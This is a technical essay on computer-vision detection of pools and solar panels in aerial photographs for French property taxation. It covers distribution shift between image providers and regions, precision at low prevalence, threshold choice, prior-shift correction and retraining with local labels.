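Height is a more direct way to tell a garden from a roof. IGN can calculate it from the overlapping photographs of the same flight, with a vertical accuracy of about 0.4 metres, which is easily enough to distinguish a roof from the ground. But matching the photographs often fails on uniform surfaces, which could include still water and dark panels. In those cases, the height of the surrounding terrace or roof would be more reliable than that of the object.

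*Solar Panel Segmentation on Aerial Images using Color and Elevation Information* (Luimstra and Bunte, 2025) tests how much height and slope data help neural networks trace solar panels. It uses 5,327 images of Emmen in the Netherlands at 7.5 cm per pixel, with heights from an airborne laser survey. The table gives the average overlap (IoU) between predicted and true outlines for two network designs, each in a small and a large version.

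| Network | Colour only | With height | With slope | With both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| U-Net, small | 0.825 | 0.828 | 0.833 | 0.830 |
| U-Net, large | 0.838 | 0.839 | 0.843 | 0.838 |
| FPN, small | 0.799 | 0.808 | 0.813 | 0.806 |
| FPN, large | 0.827 | 0.829 | 0.837 | 0.829 |

Adding slope improved every network in the table, but by no more than 0.014. Results varied by 0.006 to 0.021 between divisions of the data, so the gains are hard to separate from chance. In one example from Luimstra and Bunte, a network given height and slope traced panels in shadow better than one given colour alone.

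We can't tell from these small gains how much height would help a pool detector. At 7.5 cm, the colour images already show the panels in fine detail, so height has less to add than it might at 20 or 25 cm. The study also measured how accurately the networks traced panels, whereas a pool detector would mainly need height to reject objects on roofs.

*Improving Object Detection in VHR Aerial Orthomosaics* describes detectors that combine colour with elevation to find panels and pools. Their average precision, which summarises precision across levels of recall, was 78.5% for panels but only 44.4% for pools.

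## How new imagery changes what the classifier sees

Look-alikes can cause errors even in the photographs a network trained on. Other errors appear only when someone runs the network on new photographs, which usually differ from the old ones in several ways at once. *Mapping solar array location, size, and capacity using deep learning* (Malof, Li and colleagues, 2019) lists changes in the landscape, the colour and texture of roofs, the time of day and the camera's perspective. *What you get is not always what you see* (Hu, Bradbury and Malof, 2022) adds the type of sensor, the season and the state of the atmosphere. A pool should still be labelled a pool after any of these changes, so they are mostly covariate shift. Some cause far more errors than others, and an operator who knows which one is responsible can sometimes correct it with little effort.

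### Sun, season and camera angle

A building of height h casts a shadow of length h / tan(a) on level ground, where a is the sun's angle above the horizon. At noon this angle is roughly 90° minus the latitude plus the sun's declination, which varies from −23.4° in December to +23.4° in June. In central France, at 46° north, a six-metre house has a noon shadow of 2.5 metres in late June and about 7 metres at the end of September. IGN's aircraft fly in both months, so a pool five metres north of the house would be in full sun in one survey and in shade in another, even if the camera and the processing stayed the same.

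Shadows are even longer in winter images. *Monitoring spatial sustainable development* (De Jong, Bromuri and colleagues, 2020), a study on finding solar panels from above, discusses a satellite image of western Germany from 20 December 2016. At noon that day, the same house would cast a shadow more than 20 metres long, enough to cover many gardens completely.

Vegetation also changes with the season. The Dutch government commissions two aerial surveys a year, one at 25 cm per pixel in spring and summer and one at 10 cm while the trees are bare. If a network is trained on the sharper survey and run on the coarser one, the foliage and light differ as well as the pixel size. Even a single survey can span two seasons. The 25 cm survey of 2019 ran from February to June.

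The satellite took the December image at 20° from the vertical. At that angle, buildings lean about as far as they ever do in IGN's orthophotos, and one wall and its windows become visible. The lean also varies within an aerial survey, from almost nothing directly below the aircraft to its maximum at the edge of the frame. De Jong and colleagues point out that a slightly different flight path next time can show the same house from another angle.

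De Jong and colleagues also note that weather, camera equipment and colour processing can change from year to year, so new images of a town can look different from those a network has already processed. The objects change too. For example, black solar panels are replacing blue ones. They proposed comparing a network's performance across such conditions but left this for later work.

### The same roofs from two providers

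To measure one of these influences, researchers need images that differ in little else. The crowdsourced French dataset from Kasmi and colleagues comes close, with labelled outlines for 7,686 solar installations in both Google and IGN images. *Space-scale Exploration of the Poor Reliability of Deep Learning Models* (Kasmi, Dubus and colleagues, 2024) used the dataset to compare three kinds of shift. Cambridge University Press published a revised version under the same title (Kasmi, Dubus and colleagues, 2025).

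The researchers reduced the resolution of Google's images from 10 cm to 20 cm per pixel and used them to train a ResNet-50, a widely used image classifier with 50 layers. They then tested it on four sets of images.

| Test images | What changed | F1 | Recall | False positives among panel-free images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google at 20 cm | Nothing | 0.98 | 0.99 | 2% |
| Google at 10 cm | Pixel size | 0.89 | 0.81 | 0% |
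| Google at 20 cm, outside France | Country | 0.98 | 0.99 | 2% |
| IGN at 20 cm | Camera, processing and day of the flight | 0.46 | 0.32 | 3% |

The 10 cm images contain more detail than the training images, yet the network missed 19% of the panels in them. Every object is twice as long in pixels as it was in training, so the patterns the network's filters learned no longer match the objects. An operator can easily correct this by downsampling the new images to the pixel size of the training images. The first row of the table shows the score on Google images after this step.

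Matching the pixel size did not help with the IGN images, which already had 20 cm pixels. The network missed 68% of the panels in them, although these were largely the same panels on the same roofs.

An earlier workshop paper by Kasmi and colleagues reports error counts for the same set-up and a slightly lower F1 score of 0.44 on the IGN images. Each test used 4,321 images.

| Trained on | Tested on | Panels found | Panels missed | False positives | Precision |
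|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | Google | 1,891 | 39 | 36 | 98% |
| Google | IGN | 566 | 1,335 | 99 | 85% |
| IGN | IGN | 1,818 | 83 | 428 | 81% |
| IGN | Google | 1,815 | 115 | 264 | 87% |

When the network trained on Google images was applied to IGN images, its false positives rose from 36 to 99 and its missed panels from 39 to 1,335. Distribution shift can therefore cause many missed detections while adding few false alarms, as it did in this test.

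Someone who checked only the network's detections would hardly have noticed the failure. Of the panels that the Google-trained network reported in IGN images, 85% were real, compared with 81% for the network trained on IGN images, which found more than three times as many panels. The same could happen to a tax office whose officials check only the flags they receive. If a new set of photographs made the network miss pools, the officials would receive fewer flags and might reject a smaller share of them.

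The experiment has two limitations. First, the IGN images are harder to classify, since even the network trained on them reached an F1 score of only 0.88. The drop to 0.44 should therefore be measured from 0.88 rather than 0.98. Second, Google and IGN may have photographed the same roof on different dates. Panels appear in 1,930 of the Google test images but 1,901 of the IGN ones, perhaps because some owners installed panels between the two flights. Sun angle, season and haze may also differ within a pair. The result shows that a change of provider can make a classifier perform much worse, but we can't tell from it how much of the drop came from the camera, the colour processing or the light.

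### Which details the network used

Kasmi and colleagues also tried to find out why the panels disappeared. They used wavelets, which separate an image into details of different sizes while keeping track of where each detail is. For an image f, the wavelet transform at position x and scale s is

W(f)(x, s) = ∫ f(u) (1/√s) ψ*((x − u)/s) du

Here ψ is a short wave whose average is zero, and the asterisk marks its complex conjugate. Stretching the wave by s makes it respond to larger details, and moving it to x makes it respond to details there. The result is zero on uniform ground and large at an edge about the size of the stretched wave.

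For digital images, the simplest version takes pixels in pairs and replaces each pair with its average and half its difference. Suppose four pixels across a solar panel have brightness values of 40, 40, 100 and 40, and the bright pixel is part of the frame. The averages are 40 and 70, and the half-differences are 0 and 30. The 30 measures a fine detail, the frame. Repeating the step on the two averages gives an average of 55 and a half-difference of −15, which measures detail twice as large.

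In an image with 20 cm pixels, the first step of the wavelet decomposition captures details of 20 to 40 cm, the second 40 to 80 cm and the third 80 cm to 1.6 metres. A coarse picture of anything larger remains. The wavelet scale attribution method (WCAM) hides different parts of this decomposition, rebuilds the image each time and measures how much the network's prediction changes. It then maps the places and detail sizes that influenced the prediction.

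In one example, the panel influenced the prediction at three scales, from details within the modules to the whole group. A swimming pool in the corner of the image also influenced the prediction, but only at a scale of four to eight pixels. The map doesn't show whether the pool made the network more or less confident that the image contained a panel.

Another example compares the two providers' images of one roof. The detail that mattered most in the Google image was not visible in the IGN image, and the network's prediction changed from "panel" to "no panel". Other details were visible in both images but affected the prediction only in Google's. Heat maps made with an older method, GradCAM, suggest something similar. The network responded to one small area of the image when it predicted a panel, correctly or not, but no area stood out when it missed one.

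The researchers conclude that the network depended partly on fine detail, of 10 to 20 cm, that Google's camera recorded and IGN's did not. That size can't be quite right, because they had already reduced the training images to 20 cm per pixel, which removes most detail that small. A likelier explanation is that a sharp photograph taken at 10 cm per pixel still has crisp edges after reduction to 20 cm, while a camera that works at 20 cm produces softer ones. IGN's colour would be softer still, since its cameras record colour more coarsely than brightness. A network trained on blurred Google images found almost all the panels in IGN's, though with many more false alarms, which supports the general idea that fine detail matters.

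Larger features also played a part. For each of the 4,321 pairs of images, the researchers compared the coarse pictures, which contain only details larger than eight pixels, and measured how much the predicted probability of a panel changed between providers. The prediction tended to change less when the coarse pictures were more similar. The correlation was −0.41, which accounts for about 17% of the variation, but a simpler measure of difference between the images accounts for only about 6%. Images that differ in their coarse features probably also differ in their fine ones, so even these figures may overstate the effect of the coarse features.

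As a further check, the researchers built a classifier from a scattering transform, which uses fixed wavelet filters instead of learned features. Its F1 score was 0.57 on Google images and 0.59 on IGN images, compared with 0.47 for random guessing. They take this to mean that clean, fine features carry over between cameras but distinguish panels poorly. I would give this check little weight, because the classifier's published error rates are inconsistent. On Google images, it reportedly found 89% of the panels and missed 48%.

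### Training on the softer images

In the reverse test, a network trained on IGN images did slightly better on Google images reduced to 20 cm (an F1 score of 0.91) than on IGN's own (0.88). It missed 6% of the panels in the Google images, while the Google-trained network missed 70% of those in IGN images. Most of its errors on both providers' images were false positives, and it made fewer of them on Google's.

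Kasmi and colleagues conclude that training on sharper images doesn't necessarily make a classifier more robust. A network trained on blurry images has to use features that survive blurring, which are also present in sharp images, whereas one trained on sharp images may depend on edges that the next camera doesn't record. If this explanation is right, a network trained on older, blurrier photographs might cope with a better camera once the operator has matched the pixel size, but one trained on a clear survey could miss many objects in a later, hazy one.

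The evidence comes from one pair of providers and one type of network, though. The IGN-trained network was more robust, but it scored 0.91 on Google images, well below the 0.98 of the network trained on them.

### When the place changes

The F1 score did not fall on Google images from outside France. Kasmi and colleagues warn that this probably understates the effect of place, because their foreign sites were all fairly close to the French border. The way they collected the images may also have hidden a difference. Every image shows the surroundings of an address that a solar owner had registered with a French association, so dense city centres are probably rare.

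Classifiers can also do worse in a new place. In *The poor generalization of deep convolutional networks to aerial imagery*, Wang, Camilo and colleagues (2017) trained panel detectors on images of one American city and tested them on images of another nearby. They report a "substantial performance loss" compared with training and testing in the same city. According to Kasmi and colleagues, Wang's team attributed the loss to how hard the panels in each city were to recognise, but did not define "hard" or separate the possible causes.

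Hu and colleagues tested their panel detector across Connecticut and in San Diego, and warn that performance differences between areas "may be dramatic". They argue that good results in Fresno would not show how a detector performs in San Francisco, and that results from the densest parts of Fresno might not even hold for its suburbs. They doubt that anyone has a reasonable estimate of how well published panel detectors, including their own earlier ones, work in general.

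*ShadowTransfer* changes the city but keeps the source of the imagery the same. Mittal, Yeh and Ukkusuri (2026) built the dataset from 4,500 images of Chicago, Miami and Phoenix, all from one national aerial programme, and had people outline or check the shadows in them. They trained networks on two cities and tested them on the third. For comparison, they trained the same networks on an equal number of images from the test city.

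Leaving the test city out of training lowered the average overlap between predicted and true shadow outlines by 3.5 to 7.8 percentage points in the sharper images, depending on the network. Using four times as many training images from the other two cities narrowed the gap by less than one point. The networks mostly became less confident about real shadows and seldom added false ones, much as the French panel classifier missed panels. Mittal and colleagues found the same pattern with building outlines.

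Adjusting the brightness of the test images to match the training cities made the results slightly worse for every network and city tested, so a difference in overall brightness can't explain the loss. But the aircraft flew over the three cities on different days and in different sunlight, which matters particularly for a program that looks for shadows. These conditions, as well as the change of city, probably affected the results.

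### Bonn and Düren

De Jong and colleagues found a much larger difference between two towns in one German state. They trained a classifier on 10 cm images from across North Rhine-Westphalia and ran it on about 10,000 tiles from Bonn and Düren, which experts then checked by eye. The classifier wrongly detected panels in 2,100 of 5,246 tiles in Bonn (40%) and 177 of 4,754 in Düren (3.7%). Roughly 2% of the tiles in each town contained panels.

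The researchers also tested this network across the border in Heerlen, the Netherlands, and tested a Heerlen network in Germany. The table is calculated from their results.

| Trained in | Tested in | Tiles with panels found | Panel-free tiles wrongly reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| North Rhine-Westphalia | Held-out tiles from the same state | 88% | 7% |
| North Rhine-Westphalia | Bonn | 88% | 41% |
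| North Rhine-Westphalia | Düren | 41% | 4% |
| North Rhine-Westphalia | Heerlen | 90% | 42% |
| Heerlen | An area next to the training area | 96% | 3% |
| Heerlen | North Rhine-Westphalia | 69% | 4% |

The Heerlen network failed in Germany mainly by missing more panels, as the French classifier did on IGN images. Its precision also fell from 85% to 15%, mainly because panels were much rarer in the German sample. The share of panel-free tiles in which it wrongly reported panels hardly changed. The German network made the opposite error in Heerlen, where it found most of the panels but also reported them in 42% of the tiles without any.

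De Jong and colleagues suggest building style as one reason for these losses. Most houses in the German sample had pitched roofs, while flat roofs were more common in the Dutch sample, and the researchers had not seen some of the German panel types in the Dutch images. But the German and Dutch images also came from different aerial surveys, so the test can't separate the effect of the architecture from that of the survey.

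Bonn and Düren are a better comparison because both sets of images came from the same state survey. The network did far better on false positives in Düren than in Bonn. The researchers attribute Bonn's false positives to its denser buildings, with more windows and other objects divided into grids. However, the network missed 53 of the 90 tiles with panels in Düren, compared with only 14 of 119 in Bonn.

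Vegetation might explain the network's results in both Bonn and Düren, whereas grid-like objects in Bonn can't explain why it missed so many panels in Düren. Heat maps suggested that the Heerlen network treated greenery as a sign that a tile had no panels, and De Jong and colleagues suspect that the German network did something similar. If so, both real panels and look-alikes would score lower in a greener town and higher in a dense city.

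The evidence is limited by the small number of panels. The experts also checked squares 50 metres wide, while the network's tiles were only 33 metres wide, so some of the "missed" panels may have been outside the tiles. The researchers did not test whether the light or the camera differed between the two towns. Still, the network flagged panels in 42% of tiles in Bonn and fewer than 5% in Düren, so a single threshold was unlikely to suit both. Raising it would have removed false alarms in Bonn, but the network would have missed even more panels in Düren.

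## Why rare objects produce many false alarms

Only about 2% of the tiles in Bonn and Düren contained solar panels. When an object is that rare, most of a classifier's detections can be wrong even if it seldom makes mistakes, because it checks so many empty tiles.

Let p be the prevalence, the share of tiles that contain the object, and r the recall. Let f be the false positive rate, the share of tiles without the object in which the classifier reports one. Among N tiles, pN contain the object, and the classifier finds prN of them. The other (1 − p)N tiles produce (1 − p)fN false detections. Dividing the correct detections by all detections cancels N:

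Precision = pr / (pr + (1 − p)f)

The table applies this to 10,000 tiles and a classifier with r = 0.95 and f = 0.02.

| Tiles with the object | Correct detections | False detections | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4,750 | 100 | 98% |
| 10% | 950 | 180 | 84% |
| 2% | 190 | 196 | 49% |
| 0.2% | 19 | 200 | 9% |

Between the first row and the last, the false detections only double, while the correct ones almost disappear.

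Better recall can't make up for this. *Bad practices in evaluation methodology relevant to class-imbalanced problems* (2018) gives the example of a detector that finds every object and wrongly reports only 1% of the other cases. With one object for every 100 other cases, half its detections are still false. To reach 90% precision in the third row of the table, the classifier would need a false positive rate of about 0.2%, a tenth of its current rate.

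Accuracy, the share of all tiles that the classifier labels correctly, does not reveal the problem. It is 97.9% in the third row, but a program that labeled every tile "no pool" would score 98%.

### Reading a test score for a rarer object

Objects are usually far more common in test sets than in the real landscape. In *On Model Evaluation under Non-constant Class Imbalance*, Brabec, Komárek and colleagues (2020) warn that precision measured on such sets is often too optimistic. The solar panel classifier that Kasmi and colleagues trained and tested on IGN images had a precision of 81% when 44% of the images contained a panel. With the same recall (0.96) and false positive rate (0.18), its precision would have been about 10% if only 2% of the images had contained one.

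Brabec and colleagues advise against removing positive examples to make the test set match real-world prevalence. To reach 2%, a set with 1,000 pool tiles and 1,000 others would have to lose all but about 20 of its pool tiles, which is too few to measure recall. They recommend keeping all the tiles, measuring r and f as accurately as possible, and calculating precision for whatever prevalence is of interest.

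The false positive rate needs the most careful measurement. If a classifier makes 20 false detections on 1,000 tiles without pools, the measured rate is 2%, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 1.3% to 3.1%. With a recall of 0.95, that range puts precision between 97% and 99% if half the tiles have pools, but between 38% and 60% if only 2% do.

The formula also assumes that r and f stay the same when the prevalence changes, which can be badly wrong. The German network's precision was 5% in Bonn and 17% in Düren, although panels were about equally rare in both towns. Rarity helps explain why both figures are low, but the difference between them comes from how the network performed on the two sets of images.

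### What comparison with a register does

The following example, with invented numbers, shows how much the share of mistakes can rise when a tax office removes declared pools from its detections.

An area has 100,000 parcels, of which 10,000 have a pool. Owners have declared all but 600 of these pools. The detector finds 95% of pools (r = 0.95) and wrongly reports one on 1% of parcels without a pool (f = 0.01), so it finds 9,500 pools and raises 900 false alarms on the other 90,000 parcels.

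| | All detections | After removing declared pools |
|---|---|---|
| Real pools | 9,500 | 570 |
| False detections | 900 | 900 |
| Share that is false | 9% | 61% |

The detector is the same in both columns. Comparing its detections with the register removes 8,930 correct detections and no false ones. Of the 90,600 parcels without a declared pool, 600 (0.66%) have a pool, and the prevalence formula gives the same answer at that rate. The comparison therefore affects precision as much as moving the detector to a region where pools are 15 times rarer.

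The example assumes that every false detection falls on a parcel without a declared pool, and that the software matches each declared pool it finds to the right parcel. If some false detections fell on parcels with a declared pool, a comparison by parcel might remove them, leaving fewer false flags. If the software assigned 1% of the declared pools it found to a neighbour who has none, that would add about 89 false flags and raise the false share to 63%.

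The second assumption is that recall is equal for declared and undeclared pools. It might be lower for undeclared pools if more of them are small or under trees. If recall for undeclared pools were 0.80, the list would contain 480 of them and 65% of the flags would be false.

The 61% result is close to the French tax authority's figure of over 60%, but this isn't evidence about the French program, because with f at 0.3% instead of 1%, only 32% of the flags would be false. The example does show that a high share of false flags doesn't necessarily mean the detector is poor or the imagery has changed.

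### Choosing a threshold

Lowering the threshold can only add detections, so neither recall nor the false positive rate can fall. The next table shows the invented example at four thresholds and includes only the flags that remain after comparison with the register.

| Threshold | r | f | Undeclared pools found | Missed | False flags | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.60 | 0.0002 | 360 | 240 | 18 | 95% |
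| 0.8 | 0.85 | 0.002 | 510 | 90 | 180 | 74% |
| 0.5 | 0.95 | 0.01 | 570 | 30 | 900 | 39% |
| 0.2 | 0.98 | 0.03 | 588 | 12 | 2,700 | 18% |

The precision-recall curve plots precision against recall for every possible threshold. It usually slopes downwards, but it can rise in places where a slightly lower threshold happens to add mostly real pools. A better detector has a higher curve, while changing the threshold only moves a detector to another point on the same curve.

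The curve also depends on prevalence, so Brabec and colleagues want researchers to report the ratio of positive to negative cases with every curve they publish. They show that a change in this ratio can change which of two classifiers ranks higher. It can also change which of two thresholds is better. On a test set in which half the parcels have pools, a threshold of 0.5 gives an F1 score of 0.97 and a threshold of 0.8 gives 0.92. Among parcels without a declared pool, 0.5 gives 0.55 and 0.8 gives 0.79. A developer who chose the threshold on the balanced set would therefore choose the wrong one for the tax office, if the office also wanted the highest F1 score.

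The choice of threshold should depend on how much a missed pool and a false flag cost. Lowering the threshold from 0.8 to 0.5 finds 60 more pools and adds 720 false flags, so officials check 13 flags for each extra pool. Lowering it from 0.5 to 0.2 finds only 18 more pools, and officials check 101 flags for each. The newly taxed pools in the French trial brought in about €200 a year each. At that rate, the first year's tax would cover the extra checks if each check cost less than about €15 when lowering the threshold to 0.5, or €2 when lowering it from there to 0.2.

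On average, officials open far fewer flags per pool, 2.6 at a threshold of 0.5. This average can mislead because it includes the hundreds of easy pools that a stricter threshold would also have found.

### Why the tax authority accepts false alarms

In a written reply that Pirès Beaune and Amiel quote, the DGFiP said that a setting with fewer false positives would have missed untaxed properties, which would have been unfair to the owners who do pay. It chose what it calls a balance and relied on officials to reject the false positives before taking any action. The deputies describe the resulting rate of over 60% as a deliberate choice.

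This argument is reasonable if checks are quick and officials catch nearly all the mistakes. If 60% of flags are false, officials open 2.5 flags for each taxable pool. In the 2022 campaign the number was 1.4, by the counts in the PCC slides. Neither seems excessive for a check on a screen. But the DGFiP's reply doesn't give the number of pools a stricter setting would have missed, and the case for this setting depends on that number. If each of the last few thousand pools took 100 checks to find, the setting is much harder to justify than the average suggests.

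The deputies attribute the high rate to how the DGFiP configured the algorithm. That is probably only part of the explanation, because comparing detections with the register can produce a similar rate even when the detector is right nine times out of ten.

The main objection to a loose threshold is that the authority misses fewer pools but other people get more work. Pirès Beaune and Amiel note that the cadastral surveyors were given new checking tasks when they were already short of staff. CGT Finances' *Les conséquences du développement du numérique et de l’IA sur nos missions*, a union policy sheet on AI across the finance ministry, says that staff have to deal with errors on a massive scale, check the quality of the results and then help to improve the tool. It doesn't mention the pool detector. The Puy-de-Dôme tax office, however, found that the pool detector saved time.

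Long lists of false flags can also make the checking less accurate. *Reasoning-Enhanced Rare-Event Prediction with Balanced Outcome Correction* (2026) warns of alarm fatigue, in which people who see too many false alarms start to ignore the true ones. An official with alarm fatigue might reject real pools. An official in a hurry might instead accept false flags and send owners letters about pools that don't exist.

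Owners bear some of the consequences in that case. Gourlet (2024), a researcher at the Paris university Sciences Po, studied Foncier innovant. The concerns listed in Gourlet's slides, *Que peut l’IA pour l’action publique ?*, include that the project reverses the burden of proof and that it moves work elsewhere and hides it. Gourlet also quotes a sociologist who thought people could process IGN's photographs by hand for far less than €20 million, but the slides give no calculation for this.

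Officials mostly determine how much of the burden reaches owners. Few owners in the trial received a mistaken letter, but it is unclear from the public figures whether that was still true once more than 60% of detections were false.

### Correcting scores for a new prevalence

In a pure prior shift, where only the prevalence changes, Bayes' rule gives a correction for the network's scores. Let q be the score, read as a probability, p the prevalence in training and p′ the new prevalence. The corrected probability q′ follows from

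q′/(1 − q′) = q/(1 − q) × [p′/(1 − p′)] / [p/(1 − p)]

Suppose half the training tiles had pools and 2% of the new ones do. The odds that a random tile has a pool are then 1/49 of what they were in training. A score of 0.90 means odds of 9 to 1 in training, but 9 to 49 on the new tiles, which is a probability of 16%. A score of 0.98 means a probability of 50% on the new tiles.

The same correction applies to the register example. For a network trained on equal numbers of parcels with and without pools, a score of 0.99 means a 92% chance of a pool on a parcel drawn from all 100,000, but only a 40% chance on a parcel with no declared pool. An official who reads the score beside a flag as a 99% chance of a pool would trust the flag far too much.

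Reweighting doesn't make the network better at telling pools from panels. Williams (2020), in *The Effect of Class Imbalance on Precision-Recall Curves*, writes the rule in logarithms, where a change of prevalence adds the same constant to every score. This keeps the scores in the same order, so the correction amounts to moving the threshold. Here, a threshold of 0.5 after the correction selects the same tiles as 0.98 before it.

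The method fails when the scores aren't true probabilities. Suppose a network gives some tiles a score of 0.999, but only 90% of tiles with that score in the training area had pools. The correction turns 0.999 into 95%, but the correct probability is 16%. The method also fails when pools or their surroundings look different in the new images, because the formula adjusts only for the change in prevalence.

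### Estimating the new prevalence

Reweighting requires the new prevalence, which the operator often doesn't know. The share of tiles in which the classifier reports the object, m, is a poor substitute because it includes the false detections. But m = pr + (1 − p)f, so anyone who knows r and f from a labelled test can solve for the prevalence:

p = (m − f) / (r − f)

If a classifier with r = 0.95 and f = 0.02 reports pools in 3.86% of tiles, the corrected estimate is 2%, about half the raw share.

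Lipton, Wang and Smola (2018), in *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors*, extend this to any number of classes. "Label shift" is another name for prior shift. Their method uses a confusion matrix C, a table of how often each combination of predicted and true class occurs in the labelled data. With μ as the shares of predicted classes in the new data, it calculates

w = C⁻¹μ

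where w is the ratio of new to old prevalence for each class. The classifier can be biased or overconfident, as long as C has an inverse. With two classes, this means that r and f must differ. If they are close, the formula divides by a small number and magnifies every measurement error.

An older method, by Saerens and colleagues, estimates the new prevalence from the scores. It starts with a guess, reweights all the scores, takes their average as the next guess and repeats until the result settles. *A Unified View of Label Shift Estimation* (2020) points out that the method treats the network's scores as true probabilities, so an overconfident network can make the estimate wrong.

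Both methods also work only if pools and non-pools look the same in the new images as in the training images. Lipton and colleagues had medical diagnosis in mind, where a disease causes much the same symptoms however common it is. Pools may also look roughly the same everywhere, but "no pool" is less likely to, because it covers everything else in the landscape and changes from one town to the next. The false positive rate depends entirely on this "no pool" class.

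On held-out tiles, the German network had a recall of 88% and a false positive rate of 7%. It reported 42% of tiles in Bonn and 4.5% in Düren. From these figures, the formula estimates a prevalence of 43% in Bonn and −3% in Düren. The true prevalence was about 2% in both. A negative prevalence is obviously wrong, but the error in the Bonn estimate is harder to notice, and reweighting the scores with that estimate would leave them far too high.

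## Retraining for each new region and set of photographs

Correcting scores for a new prevalence fails when the images have also changed, as it did in Bonn and Düren. Operators usually respond by fine-tuning the existing network, which means training it further on labelled examples from the new photographs. In France, they need to do this repeatedly because IGN renews its photographs of about 32 of the 96 *départements* each year.

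A map of solar panels becomes outdated quickly if nobody updates it. *OpenPVMapper* compares the solar capacity on its map with the connection register of Enedis, the main French electricity distributor. For systems below 250 kilowatts, the map's capacity was 79% of the registered capacity at the end of 2024. A year later, the same map's share had fallen to 59% because owners had connected another 3.7 gigawatts.

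### One cycle, step by step

The table shows the steps taken when new photographs arrive. The label counts come from *Evaluating Semantic and Spatial Guidance for Foundation Model Segmentation of Small-Scale PV* (2026), in which Blushtein-Livnon, Svoray and colleagues adapted a network to photographs of one area from seven different years.

| Step | What triggers it | New labels |
|---|---|---|
| Run the current model | A new vintage or region | None |
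| Look for errors | The first results | 500 test tiles |
| Choose and label examples | More errors than the operator accepts | About 300 training tiles and 200 validation tiles |
| Fine-tune the model | A finished set of labels | None |
| Retest on new and old areas | A new version of the model | None, if the old test tiles still exist |
| Release the model | Good enough results in both areas | None |

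The developer uses the validation tiles to choose between versions of the model during training, so they can't also serve as the final test. Only 300 of the 1,000 labelled tiles are used to train the network. Three experts outlined the panels in each tile and a majority vote decided the label of each pixel, so 1,000 tiles took 3,000 rounds of outlining. Repeating this for 32 *départements* a year would take 96,000 rounds, though neighbouring areas with similar photographs could probably share training examples.

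The test tiles have to include places where the model found nothing, because its detections can look fine even when it misses most of the objects. This happened when Kasmi and colleagues' network, trained on Google images, was applied to IGN images. A later section on sampling covers how many places to check.

It also matters who does the retesting. In November 2021 the French state's digital directorate, DINUM, reviewed the tax authority's project and required independent teams to carry out the acceptance tests, because Capgemini was both advising the authority and building the software (*Avis conforme sur le projet Foncier Innovant*, 2021). DINUM expected the finished system to cost about €2 million a year to run, but gave no separate figure for labelling or retraining.

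### How accuracy grows with local labels

Blushtein-Livnon and colleagues worked in the northern Negev in Israel, where Bedouin families in more than 1,100 settlement clusters live without a grid connection. Half the solar panels there cover less than 4.3 square metres. The researchers used SAM3, a general-purpose network that outlines objects when given a phrase, a box drawn around the object, or both. They fine-tuned it on 200 to 700 tiles from each year and tested it on 500 tiles from other parts of the area.

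With both a phrase and boxes, the F1 score rose steeply to about 0.90 with 300 training tiles, then levelled off. But the boxes came from the correct answers, so they gave the network each panel's location. With only the phrase "solar panels", the score improved up to about 400 tiles. Recall then fell with more tiles, perhaps because the network had specialised in the most common kinds of panel.

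The next table gives average F1 scores across the different amounts of training data.

| Ground sampling distance | Phrase only | Boxes only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 cm | 0.37 | 0.78 | 0.87 |
| 14.5 cm | 0.81 | 0.86 | 0.92 |
| 13.2 cm | 0.84 | 0.89 | 0.94 |

A tax office doesn't have correct boxes for undeclared pools, so the first column is closer to its situation. In a small additional test with more encouraging results, the researchers trained an ordinary object detector on 700 tiles. It found 79% of the panels in one 25 cm survey, with 79% precision, and 90% in a 13.2 cm survey, with 87% precision. These figures probably overstate the detector's performance, because the tiles contained many panels. A similarly chosen set from the same area averaged 1.8 panels per tile, whereas most tiles in an ordinary landscape have none.

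The experiment also shows how much scores can vary between years in the same place. Among the three 25 cm surveys, from 2012, 2015 and 2016, the phrase-only F1 score varied by 0.28 after allowing for differences in training, and contrast also varied widely. The two 14.5 cm surveys had almost identical contrast, and their scores differed by only 0.06, which could be chance. But the two sharpest surveys differed in contrast without a significant difference in score, so contrast can't be the whole explanation.

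Training on other years only partly replaced new labels. The researchers started with the 2022 photographs and passed the best model from each survey on to the next. With the phrase alone, this raised the F1 score by about 0.08 when the new survey had 200 labelled tiles, but the advantage disappeared after about 400. Without any labels from the new survey, the earlier training made almost no difference.

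### The blue roofs overseas

In November 2023 the Cour des comptes, France's public audit office, criticised the tax authority for leaving Corsica and the overseas *départements* out of the pool search. It objected that this treated taxpayers differently depending on where they lived, and called for a quick end to it. According to Pirès Beaune and Amiel, the search had already reached Corsica that year.

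The DGFiP told the deputies that it had delayed the overseas search until it had IGN's latest photographs and the algorithm had learned not to identify blue roofs as pools. It said it had solved both problems and started using the program overseas at the end of 2024. One passage of the deputies' June 2025 report describes the overseas extension as upcoming, but the summary and the detailed account both give the 2024 date.

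The correct label for a blue roof is the same in Réunion as in Brittany. If such roofs were rare in the mainland training images, the network got little training in telling them from pools, and the error became common only where the roofs were common. The DGFiP could have raised the detection threshold, but that would have helped only if the roofs scored lower than real pools. It could also have discarded detections on mapped buildings, but this would have left errors on the roofs of unmapped buildings, which a tax office is likely to find on land with undeclared construction.

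Teaching the network the difference was therefore a sensible choice. But we have only the DGFiP's word that the problem is solved, and it didn't say in its reply how many roofs it labelled, how often the detector now confuses them with pools, or whether the retrained detector misses more real pools.

Magalie Billard, an official of the union Solidaires Finances Publiques in Réunion, also said that the island's mountains and dense population made the photographs less exact and distances harder to judge, according to ActuIA's *AI and tax fraud*. Errors in the terrain model move objects in an orthophoto. At the edge of a frame, where displacement reaches 38% of height, a five-metre error in ground height would move a pool by almost two metres. That could put the pool on the wrong parcel, and training the classifier on more labelled roofs would not correct the error.

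### Choosing the examples that teach most

The blue roofs are hard negatives, look-alikes that developers add to the training set with their correct label. If one tile in 200 showed a blue roof, a random selection of 300 tiles would include only one or two. The developer can instead run the current network over the new photographs, sort the tiles by score and label the highest-scoring ones. In training, one blue roof with a score of 0.95 contributes as much gradient at the network's raw score as 95 empty fields with scores of 0.01.

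An image of a pool mislabelled as a hard negative affects training as strongly as a correctly labelled one, but in the wrong direction. Suppose a tax office saved work by treating every high-scoring parcel without a declared pool as a hard negative. Many of those parcels would have undeclared pools, so the office would be training the network to ignore the pools it wanted to find. To avoid this, someone has to look at each image before labelling it.

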